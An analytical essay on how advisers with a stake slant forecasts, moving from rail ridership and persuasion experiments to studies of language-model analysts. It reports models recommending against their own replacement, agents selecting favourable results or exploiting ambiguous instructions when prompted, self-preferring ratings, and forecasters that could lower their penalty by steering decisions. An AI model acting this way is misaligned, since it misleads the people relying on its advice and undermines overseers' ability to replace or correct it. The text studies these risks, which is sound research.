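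Promoters who expect reviewers to halve their forecasts can double them first. Ignoring the promoters' figure and predicting ridership from what similar lines carried is safer. The closest example of this method that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found was a 1984 study that used data on light-rail systems in several countries to forecast ridership on new ones. Even this method would not show whether planners habitually underrate the bus plans they reject.

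Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommended the method when there was little direct evidence that it works for transport. They say it has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, but they rely on psychological research and Kahneman's story. They had reviewed many travel forecasts and had not found one genuine reference class forecast. Flyvbjerg later described the first practical use, for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. To learn whether the method is more accurate, someone would have to make both kinds of forecast for many projects and wait for the results.

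The researchers did not expect it to restrain planners who exaggerate on purpose. To deal with those planners, the researchers proposed independent review, penalties for deceptive forecasts, and a rule that private investors should put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, so that the investors lose money if too few passengers come.

### Persuasion by choice of explanation

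A listener can check an adviser's story against the past, which seems a good defence against slant. The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam showed its weakness in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their theory, the adviser and the listener have the same data, and the adviser proposes an explanation of it. The listener accepts the explanation if it makes the data at least as probable as her own explanation does, and then acts on it. In symbols, she accepts if

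P(data | adviser's explanation) ≥ P(data | her own explanation)

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested this theory with imaginary companies. Each company has a ten-year record of successes and failures, and its chief executive changed once, after year 2 and before year 9. The chance of success stayed constant under each executive, and an investor wants to know what it is under the current one.

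One of their records has failures in years 1, 4 and 9 and successes in the other seven years. Suppose the investor thinks that the executive changed after year 6. Four of the first six years were successes, and so were three of the last four, so she puts the present chance at 75%. Two advisers with opposite stakes could offer her these alternatives:

| Explanation | Change after year | Chance of success before | Chance of success now | Probability of this exact record |
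|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's own | 6 | 67% | 75% | 0.231% |
| Adviser who wants a high estimate | 4 | 50% | 95% | 0.242% |
| Adviser who wants a low estimate | 8 | 75% | 30% | 0.234% |

The last column multiplies the chances of what happened in each year. For the adviser who wants a high estimate, the factors are 0.5 four times, 0.95 five times for the successes since year 4, and 0.05 for the failure in year 9. Both advisers' explanations fit the results slightly better than the investor's own, so under the theory she would accept whichever she heard. Her estimate would then rise to 95% or fall to 30% without any new facts.

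The investor cares only about the present chance of success. The advisers adjust the other two numbers, the date of the change and the earlier success rate, to make their claims fit the data. An adviser recommending a plan could do the same by choosing which past programmes count as "badly run" and which show what the plan can achieve.

The investor could do much better by giving every possible date for the change and every pair of success rates equal weight at the start, then weighting each by how well it explained the record. She would arrive at 66% whatever the advisers proposed. The rule in the theory fails because it compares only two explanations, and the adviser wrote one of them after seeing the data. An investor who had already found the best-fitting explanation (a change after year 4 and a present chance of 83%) would also be safe, because no explanation the adviser preferred could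 fit the record as well.

Hearing from several advisers helps only in some circumstances. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests that the last adviser to speak has the advantage. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), which models explanations as claims about what causes what, predicts that the first adviser does. In its model, the first adviser persuades more easily and may make the listener more resistant to later explanations. The listener in this model learns the truth only as far as it suits the advisers.

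### What investors believed

Barron and Fries recruited 360 people online for a version of the experiment in which advisers knew the true success rates, and another 360 for one in which advisers saw only the same record as the investors. Half of each group were advisers and half were investors, and everyone played ten rounds. Depending on the incentive the researchers had assigned, an adviser had a better chance of a bonus if the investor's estimate was high, low or accurate. Investors knew that these three kinds of adviser were equally common, but not which kind was advising them.

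When advisers knew the truth, investors' estimates were 5.1 percentage points higher with an adviser who wanted a high estimate than with an adviser who had an incentive to be honest, and 6.4 points lower with one who wanted a low estimate. When advisers knew no more than the investors, the shifts were 4.0 and 5.6 points. The second result is more troubling because these investors knew that the adviser had no information they lacked, and so had no reason to change their estimates.

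The advisers' claims about the present executive differed by about 20 points depending on which way they wanted to push the investor. Investors' estimates moved about half as much. As the theory predicts, advisers also tended to distort the previous executive's success rate in the opposite direction, understating it when they exaggerated the present executive's.

In a further test, investors chose between a human adviser's explanation and a computer's, without knowing which was which. In one round the computer gave the true process, and investors chose the human's explanation 49% of the time. In other rounds the researchers kept the computer's claim about the present executive the same but changed its supporting details, which didn't affect investors' pay. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's explanation when these details fitted the record well than when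 they were random.

### Which protections helped

Barron and Fries tested three protections in the version where advisers knew the truth. They told investors the adviser's incentive, asked investors for their own explanation before showing them the adviser's, or stopped the adviser from seeing the company's record. Without any protection, the estimates of investors with self-interested advisers were off by 15.3 points on average. Each protection changed this average by less than one point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

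Disclosure did make investors more sceptical, but knowing that an adviser had a stake did not show them which advice to discard. About 30% of the explanations from self-interested advisers were true. With disclosure, investors' errors fell by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied and rose by about 2.4 points when the adviser had told the truth. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, although the rise on its own is not.

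These tests don't show that disclosure is useless when the adviser has no private information. An investor who ignores such an adviser loses none. Barron and Fries registered a follow-up for that setting, *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025), which tests both disclosure and asking investors for their own view first.

Competition restrained advisers better. When they saw that the computer's explanation fitted the record well, they offered better-fitting explanations and made less extreme claims. But this requires someone to supply a good rival explanation, and a city that consults one adviser about both of its plans has no one to do that.

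Advisers can also influence people with details that carry no information. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants true but irrelevant details as they judged which of two possibilities was correct. Some participants responded as if the two possibilities had become equally likely. This happened most often when the details appeared as clues in a story, and almost never when participants were told outright that there was no information. An adviser who wants to weaken a strong case for the rival plan could therefore pad it with true but irrelevant facts about staffing and permits.

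### People who slant their own beliefs

The advisers in these experiments knew which way they wanted to steer the decision. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) studied people who had a stake in the answer but nobody to persuade. Participants saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y, with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer picked a cart and an urn at random and drew one ball. Participants saw its colour and estimated the chance that it came from an X urn.

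The carts represent competing explanations of the same evidence. In one problem, purple balls make up 70% of urn X and 25% of urn Y in the first cart, but 35% of urn X and 85% of urn Y in the second. A purple ball therefore has a 74% chance of being from urn X if it came from the first cart, but only a 29% chance if it came from the second. Someone who weighs both carts properly puts the chance of urn X at 49%. Someone who uses only the cart where purple is more likely picks the second and answers 29%.

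In one block of questions, participants earned the same amount whichever urn the computer had picked. In the other, they earned 25 tokens if it had picked urn X and 5 if it had picked urn Y. Their answers could not affect this payment, but a separate prize rewarded accuracy under a proper scoring rule.

The 193 participants nevertheless raised their estimates for X by an average of 1.7 points when X paid more. Most of this increase came from the 33 people whom Qiao classified as relying on the best-fitting explanation, who raised their estimates by 8.4 points. The 132 classified as weighing both explanations raised theirs by only 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The remaining 28 mostly kept the odds they started with.

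Qiao's theory explains why this group might be more vulnerable. A wish for X makes the explanation that supports X seem to fit better. As the wish grows stronger, someone who weighs both explanations changes their estimate gradually, but someone who picks one can suddenly switch to the other. In the problem above, the switch comes when the wish makes X count about 1.7 times as much relative to Y as it should. The estimate then jumps from 41% to 83%, while someone with the same wish who weighs both carts estimates 62%.

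The size of the effect depends on how participants are sorted. When Qiao allowed some groups to make larger random errors than others, 63 people fell into the best-fit group and the effect dropped to 4.9 points, though it was still significantly larger than for those who weighed both explanations. The theory also predicts a larger effect when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The estimated effect was larger in those cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

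Rail planners could have gone wrong in the same way. A planner who wants a railway built and is choosing between two predictions of how the city will grow may come to find the favourable one more convincing and report it sincerely.

### From human advisers to AI advisers

An AI adviser can search for a convincing explanation much more thoroughly than Barron and Fries's participants could. The participants who acted as advisers chose from 71,407 combinations of a date and two success rates, with no feedback between rounds. A computer can almost instantly calculate how well each combination fits the record and offer the most favourable one that a listener is likely to accept. A good fit with past data should therefore reassure a city less when the adviser is an AI, unless the city has also seen the other explanations that fit.

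A city can't use the size of these human errors to predict whether an AI adviser would be 5% or 100% too optimistic. The rail figures reflect the influence of politicians, consultants and competition for grants as well as forecasters, and the laboratory shifts come from experiments with imaginary companies and small bonuses.

Some of the remedies also depend on people having something to lose, such as a planner's professional registration or the money an investor puts into a railway that may run empty. An AI adviser has no licence or savings, so penalties would have to fall on the company that trains or runs it. That company may not know that training has given the system a preference, and there may be no hidden memo like the Dallas analysis.

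Nobody can find out what DART's planners would have forecast for the same railway if they hadn't wanted it built. Qiao came close to this comparison by asking people the same questions with and without a stake, but the participants could remember earlier rounds. An operator can start an AI adviser afresh each time, change only what it stands to gain, and repeat the question hundreds of times, enough for a statistical test. The repetition matters because even honest analysts often reach different answers from the same data. Testing is also more urgent for AI advisers than it was for human planners, since a single AI system could advise many cities and favour the same kind of plan in all of them.

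## Language models as analysts and advisers

In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues later gave 73 teams identical data on immigration and support for social policy, and the teams' estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams were competent but made different, reasonable choices about which records to use, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit.

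These choices resemble the assumptions an adviser makes about how people will carry out a plan, but an analyst has less freedom because the data already exist. Language models can now run such analyses from start to finish, so a researcher can repeat the same analysis thousands of times, changing only the instructions.

### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three questions. The first was the red-card question, with the original data. The second was whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, with data from a randomised trial. The third was whether people who watch more television news show a stronger link between their professed ideology and their policy views, with data from American election surveys.

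For each question, the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, such as the adjusted difference in the chance of a red card, so that the analysts could not disagree merely by measuring different things. The analysts decided everything else, including how to clean the data and what to adjust for. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each run was limited to an hour or 250 messages and ended with the analyst reporting whether the data supported the hypothesis.

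The researchers also gave each analyst one of five personas, which were instructions about the attitude to take. A separate AI auditor, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and excluded invalid ones. In pilot runs, some analysts had invented their results and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit.

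| Persona | Instruction | Runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | Neutral | 23% |
| Positive | Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the overriding goal | 57% |

Models given the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those given the negative persona, on all three questions and with all four models. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether these figures include the runs that failed the audit, but they report that the audit narrowed the gap without closing it.

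Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, even though analysts given the positive persona were also told that the analysis was the last piece of evidence for a paper in a top journal. Instructing analysts to search for support caused the large shifts. This suggests that an adviser that only expects mobile clinics to work well may not bias a city's decision much. But a belief that a model is asked to adopt in a prompt may affect its analysis differently from a preference it acquired in training.

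The audit caught many of the slanted analyses, but 47% of the confirmation-seeking runs and 43% of the strong ones passed. Unlike a city, the auditor could read the code and intermediate results, so it could see when an analyst tried many methods and kept the most favourable. Someone who reads only the final report would see just the method that was kept, properly applied.

### Which choices moved the results

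The valid runs on television news produced both negative and positive estimates. The analysts varied in how many background variables they adjusted for, which regression methods they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined the survey years. In the programming trial, they varied in how they allowed for differences between developers and how they handled times recorded as zero. For the red cards, some modelled the chance of a card as a straight-line function of the predictors and others used a logistic curve, which keeps the chance between 0 and 1. They also treated repeated observations differently when calculating standard errors. Bertran and colleagues do not work out how much of the gap between personas each choice explains.

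Fixing these choices reduces the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, most of the resulting estimates were close to that team's own. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two AI agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration. Both agents succeeded when they had the original code. Without it, one agent exactly matched the published figures less than 1% of the time, even when it had a description of the statistical model. The immigration article had left out four choices, including how to treat people who gave no answer about their income, and different interpretations changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

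How a model is set up can matter as much, even without a persona or a stake. Social scientists have begun using language models to simulate survey respondents, much as a city might ask a model how residents would respond to a reminder letter. Whoever runs the simulation has to choose the model, how much to tell it about each person, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated one published simulation with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the simulated pattern of answers and the human one ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 set-ups, those that did well by one measure of accuracy often did badly by another, so an operator could defend quite different set-ups by choosing the measure.

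### The same estimates with the opposite verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues had two AI agents test whether higher immigration reduces support for social policy, using the data that Breznau's 73 teams had analysed. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each completed 20 independent runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

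| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, asked to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, asked to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdict changed even though its estimates barely did. An adviser could similarly keep its forecast for a plan but lower the standard for calling the plan a success, and a reviewer who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong.

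Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. In some of its research plans, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. It included such a rule in eleven plans when the prompt was neutral and in eight when it was asked to confirm the hypothesis. That drop is too small to explain the reversal. Claude Code withheld support in only two of the 20 runs where it was asked to confirm the hypothesis, so it must have declared the hypothesis supported in at least six of the eight with a rule. It did so in none of the neutral runs with a rule.

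Claude Code also stopped applying its rules, which seems more important. Ten neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two did after the request to confirm. One run replaced its main test, which had not reached significance, with an easier count of how many estimates pointed in the right direction. Writing down a standard in advance therefore gives little protection unless somebody checks that the conclusion uses it.

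Bertran's confirmation-seeking analysts, by contrast, also obtained lower p-values, and so stronger apparent evidence, in the red-card and programming studies. Their instructions were much longer and listed ways to search, including changes to variables, subgroups and one-sided tests. The models and data were different too, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Claude Code also had less need to search for new results, because it produced an average of 53 estimates per run even under the neutral prompt and could choose among them.

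In further runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates stayed almost the same, and the small rise in favourable verdicts could have been due to chance. This is consistent with the modest effect of belief in Bertran's experiment. The evidence on human researchers is less settled. Bertran and colleagues cite the red-card and immigration studies as evidence that analysts' prior beliefs are only weakly linked to their results, but Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the immigration data that found an association.

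Whether an AI agent refuses to slant an analysis can depend on how the request is worded. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that Asher and colleagues found two coding agents that refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but carried out the same search when it was described as a way of reporting uncertainty. The results were most inflated where the study design left the most freedom. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) similarly reports that Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, but according to the paper, this does not establish resistance to selection. In one of the paper's applications, agents chose a default measure of employment 39% of the time even when another measure gave a more significant result, so an agent's habits, as well as its instructions, can determine the analysis.

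### Talking down a real effect

Most of these experiments push the analyst towards a positive finding. Balani and Panda also pushed towards a negative one, as an adviser would for a plan it opposes. They gave a language model a fixed summary of results and asked it to explain them. Each summary described one of four results: a genuine effect, a well-tested absence of effect, a sample too small to settle the matter, or a difference that disappears after adjusting for answer length. The prompt was either neutral or asked the model to be honest, to be brutally critical, or to find something significant. The model gave 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations, and a second model judged whether each response misstated what the data showed.

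Under the critical prompt, 29 of 30 responses about the genuine effect misstated it. Without denying the numbers, they called the result suspect, for instance because of the sample size or because the effect was so uniform across different tasks. None of the 30 responses under the neutral prompt did this. The prompt that sought significance was much less effective at making responses too positive. Only 5 of all 480 responses described a result more positively than the evidence allowed.

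With the small sample, all 30 responses to the significance-seeking prompt were wrong. Most correctly declined to report a positive effect but, unexpectedly, claimed too confidently that there was none. With the critical prompt, 70% of responses to the same data contained errors. No prompt produced a factual error about the difference explained by answer length, perhaps because the summary itself showed the problem.

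Unfair criticism appears easier to get than unfair endorsement, at least from this model. In the vaccination example, unfair criticism of the pharmacy plan was also the slant that nobody could detect afterwards. But the experiment used only one unnamed model and one summary of each kind, and another model did the judging. The critical prompt also told the model not to look for positive interpretations, so some of the one-sidedness came from following that instruction.

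### Goals that somebody else supplies

An operator can give an AI adviser a goal without asking it to state anything false. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. It had understood the request, since it always identified in a separate multiple-choice test that the user wanted more than one, but it used the reading that suited its goal.

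Choi and colleagues also used tax rules of the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show whether "A and B" or "B or C" belongs together. The model acted as a tax agent and had to decide which rate applied. The researchers then swapped the two rates without changing the wording or the client's circumstances. A fixed reading of the rule would give the lower rate in only one version, so an agent that changed its reading to get the lower rate in both would be exploiting the ambiguity. This is very close to the definition of a slant, since the interpretation depends on what the agent stands to gain. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other models. Models trained for longer reasoning with the help of DeepSeek's R1 did not exploit it.

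An AI adviser can also be instructed to pursue a commercial goal, such as promoting a sponsor's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Users could remove the sponsorship's effect on all twelve by adding a prompt of about thirty tokens that asked for a table, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A table makes it harder to leave out a competing product or its price. It would help less in comparing two public plans, because the adviser would still have to fill in the staffing and start dates.

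### Leanings without an instruction

Models also favour some options without being told to. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the five-item lists, usually in first place. There is no correct number of times to recommend AI, so Trabelsi and colleagues treated this only as a measure of prominence and went on to test numerical estimates.

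The researchers used 2,004 US job records to match AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. The models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0% and those of the other jobs by 3.5%. For 495 matched pairs, they also swapped the job titles and kept the other details the same. An AI title alone raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, although recorded wages for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7% higher.

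The recorded wages are a questionable standard because they are prevailing wages, the going rates for an occupation and area. Employers of certain foreign workers have to pay at least these rates, but they can pay more. If AI specialists earn more than others in the same official occupation, these records will omit much of the difference and make an accurate model look biased.

Another experiment avoids that difficulty by comparing estimates with actual counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications US colleges awarded in AI and in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. They had the previous year's figure where one existed. Their estimates for AI programmes were about 28% more inflated than those for the matched programmes, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. An adviser with this tendency would overestimate enrolment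 in a new AI course even if nobody had an interest in promoting it.

Language models' preference for AI as a subject does not amount to a general preference for machines over people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared the trust that models express in algorithms and experts with the choices they make after seeing how each has performed, and found that the two were inconsistent. The preference for AI as a subject may simply come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data.

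*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each consistently recommended certain brands, whoever was asking and however they worded the question. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a model's preference for a source could completely outweigh the content that source provided, and that simple instructions often failed to correct this. An adviser that gives more weight to one agency's evaluations than another's could therefore favour the plans that agency has studied, even if it has no preference among the plans themselves.

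### Favouring a model's own name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour themselves and their makers. They first gave GPT-4o lists of good and bad words and asked it to write either its own name or a competitor's after each one. Through the public website, it almost always paired GPT with the good words. Through the interface for programmers, where it could not identify which model it was, the preference disappeared. The preference returned when the researchers told the model it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it it was Gemini or Claude.

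GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated security software built on one model, a medical chatbot, and a job candidate who had praised one model. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered security software 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered version 5.62. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered version 5.60 and the Gemini-powered version 5.88. Across all three situations, models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Telling them to be neutral made little difference.

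Most of these differences were less than a quarter of a point, so they would matter only in close decisions. Both models are also old now. The study does isolate the assigned identity as a cause, because the product description stayed the same while the identity changed. But the preference followed whatever name the prompt supplied, so it is poor evidence that either model has a lasting attachment to its actual developer.

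### A model judging its own replacement

An experiment on software upgrades comes closest to testing whether an adviser's stake in a decision affects its advice through unstated details. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the test scores of a system already in use and of a proposed replacement. The replacement was better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged the same case twice, once in the role of each system. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 cases in which a model recommended keeping the current system when in that system's role, but recommended the replacement when in the replacement's role.

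Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing at random would give a rate of 25%, so the lower rates are hard to interpret on their own. But random choice would also produce the opposite reversal equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that the opposite reversal was extremely rare.

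The models justified their choices with details missing from the question. When cast as the current system, they cited switching costs, operational risks and their own proven reliability, but when cast as the replacement, they called the same costs negligible. These costs are implementation details, and a reviewer who saw only one of the answers might well accept it. Migliarini and colleagues describe the pattern from reading responses and do not say how often it occurred.

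Reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were close, as expected from the arithmetic of the vaccination plans. Roughly half the cases had a gap below two points. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, a neutral judge mostly agreed with the current system when the gap was small and with the replacement when it was large. So keeping the old system was not always the slanted choice. When the gap was small, the replacement may have understated the drawbacks of switching.

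More reasoning reduced the bias without removing it. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. The rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, which suggests that a model may show less bias in a test than in ordinary use.

A low rate does not always mean good judgement. In another experiment, the models used their real names and judged real competitors by published test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any of them, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's stronger results. This looks like bias towards its own developer, although changing suppliers can cost more than upgrading within one product line.

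The prompts assigned these roles, and the models argued for whichever side they were given. A prompt telling the standard version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. The results show how a stake can shape assumptions, but not whether the models cared about their own survival. The plan was also a choice between AI systems, not a programme for people to carry out. No known study measures how a model's own stake affects its assumptions about who will staff a public programme, when it will start or how much money it will have.

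### Whether the arguments persuade people

A slanted argument affects a decision only if people believe it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (October 2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues studied arguments that draw attention to possible circumstances without adding evidence. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, but it might bounce if it lands on a trampoline. An adviser who assumes experienced crews for one plan and novices for another makes the same kind of argument.

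Palta and colleagues took 100 everyday questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose a correct and an incorrect answer to each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and one that it was not. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings by people who had seen no argument. The table gives the average changes in rating.

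| | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social, incorrect answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General knowledge, correct answer | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General knowledge, incorrect answer | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, and adding the argument in favour reversed less than half of the drop in ratings. The scale may explain part of this, since a highly rated answer has more room to fall than to rise. Arguing only for a correct answer even lowered its rating, perhaps because calling an obvious answer "plausible" suggested doubt to readers. An adviser may therefore make a good plan look worse by defending it weakly as well as by criticising it.

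People in that experiment had nothing at stake and were judging short questions about ordinary life. Advice may have less influence on real choices. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a decision with an AI chatbot, discuss it with another participant, or not discuss it at all. They were deciding how much to benefit others, and the choice had real consequences for them. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did.

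People can decide how generous to be without a forecast, but a city council has little basis of its own for judging how many residents a mobile clinic will reach. What the advice encourages may also matter. The same paper cites an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI.

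## Scoring rules for an expert with a stake in the decision

If people cannot reliably resist slanted advice, they could try to pay the adviser in a way that removes its reason to slant. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out when this is possible. In his example, a mayor planning a civic ceremony asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. If it is above some threshold, she will rent a banquet hall, and otherwise she will use the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it.

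Suppose the threshold is 40%, the true chance of rain is 30%, and the hall is worth b dollars to the forecaster. The mayor pays a fixed fee minus a quadratic penalty, which is a dollars times the squared gap between forecast and outcome. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21a, because

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

A forecast just above 40% moves the ceremony indoors and has an expected penalty of 0.22a, which is 0.01a more than that of an honest forecast. The expert therefore gains by lying whenever b is more than 0.01a. If a is $1,000, a benefit of $11 is enough to make lying worthwhile.

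A lie costs the forecaster *a* times the square of the distance between the forecast and the true chance, so small lies cost very little. If *a* is $1,000 and *b* is $40, the forecaster gains by reporting just over 40% whenever the true chance is between 20% and 40%.

A mayor who knew about the $40 could raise her threshold to 60%. The forecaster would then report 60% whenever the true chance was between 40% and 60%, and the ceremony would end up in the right place. But the mayor couldn't tell where in that range the true chance lay, so the forecast would be of little help if she also had to decide how many umbrellas to buy. Boutilier points out that such second-guessing generally leaves the decision maker unsure what the expert believes.

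### Paying for the stake

Boutilier's solution is to count the forecaster's private benefit as part of her pay. He calls the total her net score:

net score = payment + the expert's own benefit from the decision

The mayor calculates the usual quadratic payment and subtracts $40 if she rents the hall. The forecaster gets the $40 back from the hall, so her net score is the quadratic payment, and she does best by reporting her true belief. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule. He proves that a payment makes honest reporting the expert's best choice only if it equals a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the chosen decision.

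A forecaster who faces a deduction may prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor picks the hall anyway. The mayor can avoid this by adding $40 when she uses the park instead of subtracting it when she uses the hall. The payments for the two venues still differ by $40, so the forecaster is still honest, and with a large enough fixed fee the forecaster has no reason to stay silent. This costs the mayor more, so Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests match the decision maker's, or whose stake is small compared with hers, unless she can require them to answer.

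The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold. She can promise to adjust the payment based on the venue she chooses, and the forecaster only needs to be able to check her choice afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without adjusting the payment would make lying less attractive, but a forecaster with a good guess about the threshold would still lie.

The mayor does need to know how much the hall is worth to the forecaster. Suppose she knows the forecaster's benefit from each venue only to within a range of width δ, and bases the adjustment on the middle of each range. Boutilier shows that the forecaster can then gain at most δ by lying. With the quadratic penalty, this means she will move her forecast by no more than

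√(δ / a)

If δ is $10 and a is $1,000, she may still move it by 10 percentage points. To halve that, the mayor has to cut her uncertainty to a quarter or quadruple the penalty.

Shading also does limited damage to the decision, because it changes the venue only when the true chance is near the threshold, where the mayor hardly cares which venue she uses. If her loss from using the wrong venue grows by $50 for each percentage point between the true chance and the threshold, shading by 10 points can cost her at most $500. Boutilier adds that heavy penalties are needed only for lies near a threshold, since other lies don't change the decision.

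An operator could apply this to an AI adviser if the stake were a known sales commission. A preference that the adviser acquired by accident in training is much harder to handle, because nobody knows how strong it is or even which plan it favours. The operator could ask the adviser about its preference, but preliminary results by Boutilier and Tuomas Sandholm suggest that, when the decision maker then takes the best option, no payment can in general make the adviser report both its forecast and its stake honestly. A developer could also make the accuracy reward very large, as the formula suggests, but that helps only if the adviser does weigh its preference against the reward.

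### Why accuracy alone can reward steering

The mayor can score the rain forecast wherever she holds her ceremony, because she will find out whether it rained either way. Boutilier's results depend on being able to score the forecast whatever the decision. A city choosing between two plans sees the result of only the plan it adopts, so it can't score a forecast about the other.

Suppose a city wants more children to reach a reading standard and will fund either tutoring, which has an 80% chance of meeting the target, or a reading app, which has a 5% chance. The adviser has no preference between the plans and chooses its forecasts only to minimize its expected quadratic penalty. If it reports both chances honestly, the city funds tutoring and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it instead reports 4% for tutoring and the true 5% for the app, the city funds the app, which will almost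 certainly fail as forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. Without extra care, 90% of a certain type of intensive care patient die, and with it 20% die. An honest predictor would lead the hospital to give the care, but the predictor's expected quadratic penalty is lower for patients who don't get it (0.09 rather than 0.16), because their deaths are easier to predict. The predictor therefore does best by claiming that more than 90% would die even with the care, so that the hospital withholds it.

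Hudson describes several ways an AI system could come to choose its forecasts for their effects, even if its developers don't intend it to. The system might search for the forecast with the highest expected score. Competition between models might favour those that steer decisions. Or a system trained only on past events, which it could not affect, might keep pursuing a high score once people act on its answers.

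### Othman and Sandholm's theorem

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring formula in a large class solves this problem. They considered a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast, and scores that treat all options and all outcomes alike. Under any such score, the expert either has no positive reason to be honest about the chosen option or has a reason to lie about the others.

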